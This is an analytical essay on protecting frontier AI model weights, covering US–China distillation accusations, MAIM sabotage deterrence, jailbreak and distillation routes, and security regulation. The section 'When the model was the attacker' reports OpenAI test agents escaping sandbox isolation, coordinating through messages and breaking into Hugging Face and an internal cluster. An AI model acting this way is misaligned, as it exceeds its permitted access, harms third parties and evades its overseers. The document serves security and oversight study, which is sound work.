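US threats intensified in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and designation on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. US officials also raised the issue that month at talks in Chengdu. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, according to Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*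 (2026).

In September three US security agencies accused six companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling AI models, and said they had probably acted "with knowledge of the Chinese government" (Shepard 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). China's embassy rejected the accusations. By mid-October the US government had not put any of the six on the Entity List for distillation (CTB with Zhou Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

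Detection and attribution were therefore good enough for a public accusation, but the penalty did not follow. One reason may be that distillation is not illegal in itself, so officials would have to show where it becomes theft. Sanctions can also harm the country that imposes them. A week after the Ding sanctions, China proposed rules that would let it bar foreign companies that infringe Chinese trade secrets from trading with or investing in China. An attacker who expects the risk of such a dispute to make the victim's government hesitate will take the threat of sanctions less seriously.

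It was also unclear how much sanctions would achieve. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argued that a sanctions listing might put off Moonshot's American customers and hurt its business, but noted that nobody knew how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation.

Making models harder to copy seems to have had a quicker effect than threatening punishment. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with the Chinese developer Z.AI said in November that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A US rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect the same month and could delay the model further. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*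 (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the safeguards to have a more immediate effect and the chip rule to matter more for large training runs. The claim about GLM-5.5 comes from one anonymous source, and a large model can be late for many reasons. But it fits the pattern of the past year, in which the US government threatened punishment while the companies made copying harder.

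### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe a more drastic kind of deterrence. They argue that a state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it and endanger everyone if it didn't. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, missiles. If every state expects this, each may decide not to race to build superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

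Unlike mutual assured destruction, MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja explain that a rival would disrupt a project because it looked dangerous, whether or not anyone had attacked first. The threat also works if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. MAIM is therefore closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment, and it avoids the attribution problem that makes theft harder to punish.

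This threat does little to deter theft, however, because rivals would act on it when a state builds superintelligence rather than when it steals a model. Hendrycks and Khoja even treat espionage against rival AI projects as part of an intelligence agency's normal work. The threat could still reduce what a state gains from stealing a model to automate its own AI research, because that research would need large data centres, which rivals could attack. But a state that wanted the model's help with hacking could run it on a few servers in an ordinary building, and destroying those servers would not destroy other copies of the model.

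MAIM is also hard to reconcile with strong security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which it considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They add that hardening takes time and money away from research, so the threat of sabotage slows a racing state even if nobody carries it out, and that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. This suggests that states could still threaten hardened projects, but only with missile strikes, the most dangerous form of sabotage.

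Securing model weights partly conflicts with deterrence based on the threat of sabotage. A cap on outgoing data stops a thief from copying the model but leaves the power lines and cooling as exposed to sabotage as before. Isolated networks, signed code and tamper-resistant chips keep out saboteurs as well as thieves, so a lab that reached SL5 would weaken the threat of covert sabotage whether or not it meant to.

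Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On that view, some vulnerability to theft could help prevent war. This seems a poor reason to guard weights less carefully, because a model that one state can steal may spread further, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of rogue actors getting hold of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology.

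Critics doubt that MAIM would stop even a race. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argue that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme gets sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because rivals could escalate in steps and push the racing state towards less risky methods. Their reply is a reasonable case that the threat could slow a determined state, but not that it would deter one. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years. Nobody has automated the whole process, so neither side has much evidence about the speed.

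### Which attackers can be deterred

Deterrence adds most to tailored controls when the attacker is an employee. Personal logs and two-signature rules make theft less likely to succeed and the culprit easier to find. After Edward Snowden leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency, the agency adopted two-person approval for high-risk tasks, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits, according to AI Frontiers. A lab that does the same should tell its staff that it monitors access, but keep the details secret. It should also watch people who are about to leave, because a thief who has reached a country that won't extradite has much less to fear.

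Rival companies are the next easiest to deter. A company that sells abroad could lose customers and suppliers, and the theft may be noticed if it uses the stolen model in a public product. But companies have to believe they would be penalised, and the distillation dispute gives them reason to doubt it. Sanctions would matter less to a company that mostly sells at home and has its government's support.

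Whether criminal groups can be deterred depends largely on where they live. Police can arrest some of them, and a group that tries to sell the weights has to reveal itself to buyers, one of whom may be an undercover officer. A group protected by a friendly government mainly risks wasting its time and money, so good defences will discourage it more than the law will.

The threat of punishment does little to deter a capable state, because the gain is too large, the chance of proof is too small, and the victim's government has other interests to protect. Strong controls may still persuade a state to wait or to use an easier route, such as distillation. But a developer can't count on that, and should choose its security level assuming the state will try.

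## Dangerous capabilities obtained without stealing the weights

Attackers may be able to obtain a model's dangerous capabilities without stealing its weights. They can use the model through an account, get into a version with fewer safeguards, train their own model on its answers, or download a comparable model that another company has released. Limits on copying the weights prevent none of these, because none requires a copy of the developer's weights.

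### Four routes to the same ability

Suppose a criminal group wants a model's help to break into hospital computers. If the group uses an ordinary customer account, the model refuses most such requests, so the group has to disguise them or find a jailbreak. A few useful answers may be enough for one attack, but the developer can read the requests and close the account.

A version of the model without safeguards would be far more useful to an attacker. Developers run such versions to learn what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", as quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Anyone who took over a tester's account could use nearly all of the model's capabilities until somebody noticed.

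Distillation produces a separate model that the original developer can't switch off. Nobody can withdraw an openly released model either, though running one may take a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*. At four bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, so running it would require at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That is too much hardware for a hobbyist, but a group could get it by renting three servers.

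| Route | What the attacker gets | Controls that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account with weak safeguards | Whatever answers get past the filters | Filters, monitoring, closing accounts |
| Version without safeguards | Nearly the full ability, while access lasts | Vetting users, logging their work, isolating test systems |
| Distillation | A separate model with some of the skills, permanently | Identity checks, detecting bulk collection, hiding the model's working notes |
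| Openly released model | A full copy of that model, permanently | The decision whether to release; afterwards, only society's defences |

### How distillation works

The word originally had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a small "student" model learned to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to the possible outputs, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains. Suppose the teacher gives the next word in a medical note a 90% chance of being "influenza" and a 10% chance of being "pneumonia". Training adjusts the student to make this error score as small as possible:

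−(0.9 log q₁ + 0.1 log q₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the student's probabilities for the two words. The score is lowest when they equal 0.9 and 0.1, so the student also learns that pneumonia is a reasonable second guess.

A customer of a closed model usually sees only the word the model picked. The score for that example is then just −log q₁, and the student would need many similar examples to learn about the model's second guess. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* therefore describes today's practice as closer to making synthetic data, which is training text that a model has written.

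A company that wants a better coding model would start by writing a large set of programming problems and sending them to a stronger model. It would then run the code it gets back, discard whatever fails, and train its own model, which can usually already program a little, to predict the remaining answers token by token. It can also have the stronger model write new problems or grade its own model's attempts, and use the grades to reinforce the approaches that scored well.

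The amount of text varies widely. RLHF Book lists one training set from 2023 with 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and another from 2025 with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. According to a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a second OpenAI model translate them, producing only 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. Part of the attraction is that a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

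The student mainly improves at whatever the prompts covered and doesn't acquire the teacher's full range of abilities. Its developer still needs chips to train and run it. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation leaves a developer waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

If a model refuses questions about pathogens, someone collecting its answers to train another model gets mostly refusals, which are useless for teaching virology. Good safeguards therefore also limit what can be learned directly through distillation. They do less to prevent the distillation of cyberattack skills, because much of the necessary skill is ordinary programming and use of software tools, which developers sell to everyone.

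Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. This is plausible because someone collecting programming answers has no particular reason to collect refusals too. The distilled model's developer could still add its own safeguards, so their absence is partly that developer's choice.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it because it makes especially good training material. In October 2026, Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's handling of such reasoning traces that could make distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

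### The accusations of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models, according to testimony by Mahmood. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reported that Google had documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

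Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected about 13 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 150 million. MiniMax's total would exceed the largest training set in RLHF Book's list. DeepSeek could still have learned something useful from well-chosen answers, but 150,000 exchanges can't explain most of what its models do. Anthropic's list of targeted skills consisted mainly of reasoning, programming and tool use, and included nothing about weapons.

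Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, and that other companies had confirmed some of the identifications. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

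These details are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic published a description of its evidence rather than the records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

In June, Anthropic wrote a letter blaming operators linked to Alibaba for the largest campaign yet against its models. Reuters saw the letter, and *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) described it in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In July, Michael Kratsios, a senior technology official in the Trump administration, said the United States had intelligence that Moonshot had relied on Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi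 K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers quickly pointed to the lack of published evidence.

The September advisory from three US security agencies gave more detail about all six companies it accused, including which models each had targeted. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost left out the cost of data from distillation. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

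In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claims as lacking evidence and legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed out that Chinese models had appeared very soon after the leading American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard because American companies distil Chinese models too. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

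The argument about timing is fairly weak, because a company can collect answers from older American models for years and switch when a new one comes out, even if a short gap leaves less time to learn from the newest. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot releases its models openly, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access in China and restricts the use of its models' answers to train competitors. The strongest complaint against the Chinese companies is therefore about false accounts and broken terms, much less about the technique.

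The campaigns probably took place on a large scale, given how many separate companies and agencies reported them. Their effect is much less certain. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. The origin of a skill is also becoming harder to trace because, as Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today*, developers can now use strong open models as teachers. A model could pick up some of Claude's habits from such a teacher without its developer using Claude.

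### Catching a distiller

The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A per-account limit would therefore catch few distillers unless it also restricted many ordinary customers. Individual prompts can look harmless too. Anthropic checks for the same narrow type of request arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and for accounts that share payment methods or act in unison.

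Closing fraudulent accounts is slow. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 of them at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic responded by tightening its identity checks and sharing information with other labs and cloud companies.

The US agencies also suggested that developers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would spoil the training data without alerting them. The Next Web objected that customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. The objection is strong where people rely on those answers for medical or engineering work. Refusing requests openly would reveal more to distillers, but it would also let customers flagged by mistake complain.

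### Different safeguards for different customers

To limit misuse by individual customers, a developer can also give the public a restricted version of a model and reserve a less restricted version for people it has checked. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, as were Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

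These tiers are threat-specific controls, designed to stop an attacker who can open an ordinary account but would fail a check of identity and purpose. They are also designed for people who need the same abilities the attacker wants, mostly to test models or defend computer systems. After the July incident, for example, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme to help the company strengthen its defences.

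Hugging Face needed such access earlier, when closed models blocked its investigation and it had to switch to an open model. Vetting therefore has to happen before an attack, which is hard on small organisations that don't expect to be attacked.

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 100,000 people ask a model for security help and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that blocks 95% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else stops 95 attackers but also blocks nearly 5,000 legitimate users. If the developer vets 60,000 of the legitimate users and lifts the filter for them, the filter wrongly blocks only about 2,000. But if ten attackers also pass the vetting, the number of attackers who get help rises from 5 to about 15.

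A few mistakes in vetting can therefore outweigh a good filter. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. It has strengthened the checks on all three, which presumably means more paperwork and delay for real students and researchers. An attacker could also avoid vetting by taking over a vetted user's account, so the developer has to keep monitoring users after admitting them.

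OpenAI reduces these risks by limiting access to a small group of testers, each of whom it can know well. But this leaves most defenders without Astra's full abilities, at a time when attackers may have comparable tools.

### When the model was the attacker

The attacker in the July incident was already inside OpenAI, so nobody had to pass a check or steal a password from its staff. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran AI agents on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access and the usual product safeguards turned off.

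*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test problems. Some of these may have had no solution. Agents stuck on them got around their isolation, left messages for one another and searched for answers elsewhere. The search led them into Hugging Face's systems, where they also obtained some private data. They later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

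No one had told them to do any of this. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face still had to treat the incident as a serious intrusion, because stolen credentials are a risk even when the attacker means no harm.

The incident shows that a threat list can leave out an attacker nobody thought of. A developer preparing for spies, criminals and dishonest employees would normally treat a model under test as something to protect. OpenAI's model was also the attacker, and it had constant access to the developer's computers without having to bribe an employee. RAND's classes could describe how capable such an attacker is, but a security team would first have to think of including it.

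Communication between AI agents also undermines a common assumption in risk estimates, that attempts are independent. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its isolated computer. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. One escape usually means only one loose agent if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, the first to escape can tell the others how, and all 1,000 can get out.

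Broader security measures could have limited the damage without anyone predicting this attacker. An OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance. They repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. Monitoring every sensitive system and passing warnings to the right people are ordinary parts of a generic programme. The isolation is a harder case, because OpenAI had tested it and the agents got past it by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

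OpenAI has since separated its test systems more thoroughly, so that one compromised service should not give access to the internet. It has also tightened access to model weights. It requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

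In OpenAI's later tests, the safeguards from its public product made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so the monitor may do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. Developers have to switch off refusals to test hacking ability, but they can leave monitoring on.

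Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the period from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's cluster. Security advisers quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said it was still unclear which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

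### Whether guarding the weights is still worthwhile

If capabilities can leak in so many ways, a developer might question spending heavily to protect the weights, arguing that strong weight security mostly slows research while attackers use another route. OpenAI itself expects many other models, including open ones, to match the capabilities behind the July incident soon.

How much securing the weights reduces risk depends on how easily an attacker could get the same capability another way. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a year and, independently, a 50% chance of getting the capability by other routes. Cutting the risk of theft to 1% lowers the total chance only from 55% to 50.5%, so the money would be better spent elsewhere. But if the other routes offer only a 5% chance, the same improvement cuts the total from 14.5% to about 6%.

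The calculation treats every route as equally harmful, which favours the objection. A jailbroken account gives some answers for a limited time while the developer monitors it. Distillation gives selected skills after a lot of work. A thief with the weights gets every ability the model has, including any the developer never discovered. The thief can also remove the trained refusals, run many copies without anyone watching, and distil the model more efficiently than a customer could, because the weights reveal the probability of every possible word.

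This reply is convincing when the attacker is a state or company that wants lasting use of the whole model. It is weaker when the attacker needs help with a single attack, since one successful jailbreak might enable as much harm as the full weights. Against that attacker, a developer may prevent more harm by improving its filters and vetting than by adding another layer of security around the weights.

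Openly released models are the most serious part of the objection, because they can make an older closed model hardly worth guarding. But the developer's newest model probably has some dangerous abilities that no open model matches yet.

Anthropic expects that closing the other routes to dangerous capabilities will make theft more tempting, so a developer that tightens its customer checks should strengthen the defences around the weights at the same time.

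## Who defines the threat and who checks the defence

Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves which attackers to plan for and whether their defences are good enough. Outsiders can read a company's framework and perhaps see a certificate, but they rarely learn whether hired testers managed to steal a dummy copy of the weights. A developer that cuts back on security saves time and money, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people.

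Regulators and trade bodies in other industries have dealt with similar problems for decades. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares US security rules for chemical sites, nuclear plants, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, government contractors and cloud services. It also draws on interviews in early 2025 with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few of them worked at AI labs at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part so early in a new administration.

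Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that little public data exists on how secure the regulated firms are, so they could not conclude which approach gives the best security. Their cases do show how a system of rules can break down.

### Three ways to write a requirement

Mitch and colleagues distinguish prescriptive and outcome-based requirements, much as the IAEA does, and add risk-informed ones. For the developer whose 200 researchers can copy the weights, a prescriptive rule might require two signatures for every export. An outcome-based rule might require only that no single employee be able to remove the weights. A risk-informed rule varies with the danger. It might apply only once the model passes a capability threshold, and then require the developer to assess who would want to steal the weights. Many real systems combine all three.

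Any of these can be threat-specific or generic. Cyber Essentials prescribes five controls, which its designers chose with a particular attacker in mind. An outcome such as "secure your computer systems" specifies no attacker, so a firm could claim to have met it after stopping only amateurs. Mitch and colleagues give an example of an outcome that does specify one, in which labs with the most powerful models would have to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, removing or altering the weights. No lab could prove that it meets this requirement if it is read literally, so a regulator would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

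The usual complaint about prescriptive rules is that they encourage box-ticking, where a firm completes the listed steps and assumes it is secure. A cybersecurity expert made this point in an interview with Mitch and colleagues, who also cite a 2011 government audit of the electricity industry. But a security manager told them that the prescriptive rules for classified contracts were easier to follow because they left so little room for doubt. A handful of interviews can't show which experience is more common.

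Fixed rules can also fit a site badly. If a university keeps dangerous chemicals in one building on an open campus, a rule requiring a perimeter fence would achieve little, while good locks and access checks on that building would help a lot. A rule requiring all weights to stay at one site might suit a model that only researchers use, but not one that serves customers from several data centres.

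Regulators also have few detailed rules to adopt for model weights. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's benchmarks for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security standards and guidance, including SP 800-53. They found no explicit standard for several important measures, such as monitoring how software interacts with the weights or having four independent layers of security. They also found that existing standards don't cover limits on a model's output. A regulator that prescribed these measures today would have to invent the details, and might write a poor design into law before anyone had tested it.

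Flexible rules avoid that mistake but require more from both firms and regulators. The firm has to assess its own risks and justify its plan, and the regulator needs staff who can tell whether a plausible plan is actually good. Small health-care providers in the United States struggled with their risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. Frontier developers can afford large security teams, so this is less of an obstacle for them. It is probably harder to find regulators who understand the developers' systems well enough to challenge them.

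### Payment cards and chemical sites

Shops, banks and payment processors have similar systems and handle the same kind of data, so the card industry's standards council could write prescriptive rules for all of them. Its 12 detailed requirements cover matters such as network access and testing. A firm that can't meet a requirement as written may use another measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same goal.

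Part of the checking relies on automated scanners that look for known weaknesses from outside a firm's network. According to Mitch and colleagues, independent researchers found that some scanners did not reliably detect these weaknesses, so firms sometimes received certificates despite serious flaws. The checking failed more than the prescriptive rules did. A rule requiring firms to repair known flaws would have been sound, and an outcome-based rule would have failed in the same way if inspectors had relied on the same scanners.

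The US programme for chemical sites, known as CFATS, relied mainly on outcomes and applied only to sites that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. Those sites had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems, but each could choose its own measures. Each site wrote a security plan, which Department of Homeland Security officials reviewed and helped to improve. This approach seems sensible for regulating both a large refinery and a university laboratory.

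Yet in 2020 government auditors found that the department had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for the programme in more than ten years, and that some sites no longer found it relevant. The goal of securing computer systems was still valid, but sites needed current advice on what it took to meet it. This weakens the argument, often made by supporters of outcome-based rules, that such rules keep up with new threats because they don't name particular technologies. A standard for model weights could become outdated much faster, because attackers' abilities have already changed considerably since RAND published its scores in 2024.

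Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, and the agency in charge could no longer enforce the rules. Mitch and colleagues do not measure what happened to security at the sites afterwards. A security law for AI developers would likewise need a permanent basis or a reliable process for renewal, because a hostile state can wait for the inspections to stop.

### Who checks, and how often

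Firms that assess themselves tend to overestimate how well they comply. The US government relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years of its rules on health records. When it began to audit a sample of organisations, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login and handled sensitive information badly. Many contractors now need an outside firm's assessment before they can win a contract.

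These failures don't necessarily mean the firms lied. A company may believe that every account needs a second login step and not know about an old server where nobody switched that rule on. An outside assessor has less reason to accept the company's description of its own network.

Outside checks only work if there are enough people to do them. At one point, the government had only 60 investigators for the more than one million organisations covered by the rules on health records. The federal programme that approves cloud services had a similar shortage, and delays led some agencies to use services it had not approved.

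Frontier AI is much easier to supervise in this respect because it has only a few developers. A small expert team could visit each one regularly, review the design of its weight storage and follow up on every failed test. This makes outcome-based rules more practical for AI than for hospitals, provided the government can recruit the experts.

### What each side knows about the threat

An inspector can only check a defence against threats that somebody has described, and no single organisation knows enough to describe them well. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state can break into a certain make of network switch, and a frontier developer uses that switch in front of its weight store. The agency doesn't know what equipment the developer uses, and the developer doesn't know about the flaw, so neither knows that the weights are in danger.

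Governments already share such information with companies, but people who spoke to Mitch and colleagues complained that it was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies had to deal with too many agencies. One industry expert wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often find for themselves, and more assessments that would help executives decide how much to spend. A list of suspicious internet addresses may help a developer block an attack this week, but evidence that a state has made stealing weights a top priority could persuade it to start building the protections for SL4.

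A government can pass on secrets by giving some of the developer's staff security clearances. They can then hear the full intelligence, but only in specially secured rooms, and may not be able to repeat it to colleagues. If the head of security knows that a switch is unsafe but can't tell the engineers why, they may put off replacing it to do work that seems more urgent. Microsoft had a similar gap between what its analysts knew about Storm-0558 and what the engineers of its identity system built.

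The alternative is a "tearline", a declassified summary that leaves out how the agency obtained the information. Mitch and colleagues describe how this could work for an email campaign that tries to trick AI researchers into revealing passwords:

1. An intelligence agency writes a tearline with the signs of the campaign.
2. A single lead agency sends it to the security teams at all the labs.
3. Each lab searches its own systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing.
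4. The lead agency combines the answers, removes the labs' names and passes the results to the intelligence agencies.
5. Labs that found signs of the campaign receive more detail.

A lab's report that it found no sign of the attacker is useful because it helps show which labs the attacker has left alone. A lab may still hesitate to reveal a break-in to the government or its competitors. Mitch and colleagues also warn that industry has ignored some earlier government platforms, and suggest finding out what labs need before building another.

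A threat description can also help attackers. If a regulator announced that labs had to stop attacks through stolen passwords but not through tampered chips, a state would know to invest in tampering with chips. Anthropic already reveals something similar by publicly excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. But if it kept the exclusion secret, customers and lawmakers could not object to it. The outline of the threat could be public and the details restricted, as they are for nuclear plants. The public could then know that a lab must withstand a state that has recruited an employee, while only the lab and its inspectors would know which tools and routes the tests cover.

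### Government testers and staff checks

Some government teams can test a defence using classified intelligence about how a particular state operates, which a hired company lacks, and they may have more time. The US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months simulating a state attack on a civilian federal agency, whereas Mitch and colleagues found that commercial tests typically last two to three months. Government teams already test defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure for free. If they also tested AI labs, they could imitate a state attack much better than any test most labs could buy, though still on a much smaller scale than the attacks in RAND's top category.

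These teams are scarce, however. They already had trouble keeping staff before CISA lost members of its own team in early 2025. Labs may also be unwilling to let officials into their networks, because the officials could see trade secrets or customers' data and might find problems that lead to more regulation. A lab that worries that its own government might attack it has another reason to object, since a successful test would show officials its weaknesses.

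Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which the testers and the lab's defenders work together. The defenders watch each attack and learn how to detect it. This builds trust and probably improves security faster than a surprise test, but it can't show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack unaided. A regulator that wants that evidence would still need unannounced tests.

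The government could also help check staff, since it has records that a private employer can't search. It could give selected researchers full security clearances, but these are open only to US citizens, and AI labs employ many people from abroad. A more limited background check could include foreign citizens, though it would need new legal powers. The simplest option is for labs to submit names and receive a pass or fail, as chemical sites did under CFATS. That screening found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access to the sites.

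Terrorist watchlists are unlikely to reveal a researcher whom an intelligence service recruited last month. Checks for rare threats also produce many false alarms. Suppose 2 of 5,000 employees are spies, and a check flags half of all spies and 1% of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 50 innocent people. If the lab barred everyone flagged, it would lose about 50 honest employees and still have one spy. A flag would be more useful as a reason to investigate further, combined with access limits for everyone.

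### What current rules require

Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law. The most detailed public text on protecting weights is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it offers companies a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

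The code takes a threat-specific approach but leaves the choice of threat to the developer. Each developer must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and take account of what the developer's models can do now and are likely to do later. Foreign intelligence services are not named. A developer should include them if it expects them, but could leave them out by claiming that it doesn't. The European Commission's AI Office could then object that the remaining risk is unacceptable, though the developer also writes the criteria for what is acceptable.

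The code then lists security objectives, each with one or more measures for achieving it. A company can replace most of these measures if it explains how the alternative meets the same objective. For unreleased weights, they include:

- a register of every device and place that holds a copy
- alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys in protected hardware
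- a check at least every six months of who and what may access the weights
- hardened software interfaces, for example with limits on output
- background checks on people who could read or alter the weights

The developer with 200 researchers would have to restrict direct access to comply, because the code calls for limiting the number of people who have it. But the code sets no maximum for that number and no figure for the output limit. Two developers could sign the code and follow it in good faith while one lets 20 people copy the weights and the other lets 150.

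The code was ahead of the first SL5 draft in one respect, because it counts a model that tries to copy its own weights or sabotage its developer as an insider threat and calls for sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model's code). OpenAI had isolated its agents before the Hugging Face incident, but they still got out, so how much assurance a listed sandbox provides depends on how well it has been tested.

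The code requires less for testing. Companies need regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and they would probably judge that themselves. They should attack their own defences frequently, but only "as appropriate" to the risk. A developer with a large security team could therefore do most of the checking itself, although the history of health records and defence contracts suggests that self-regulation fails at this step.

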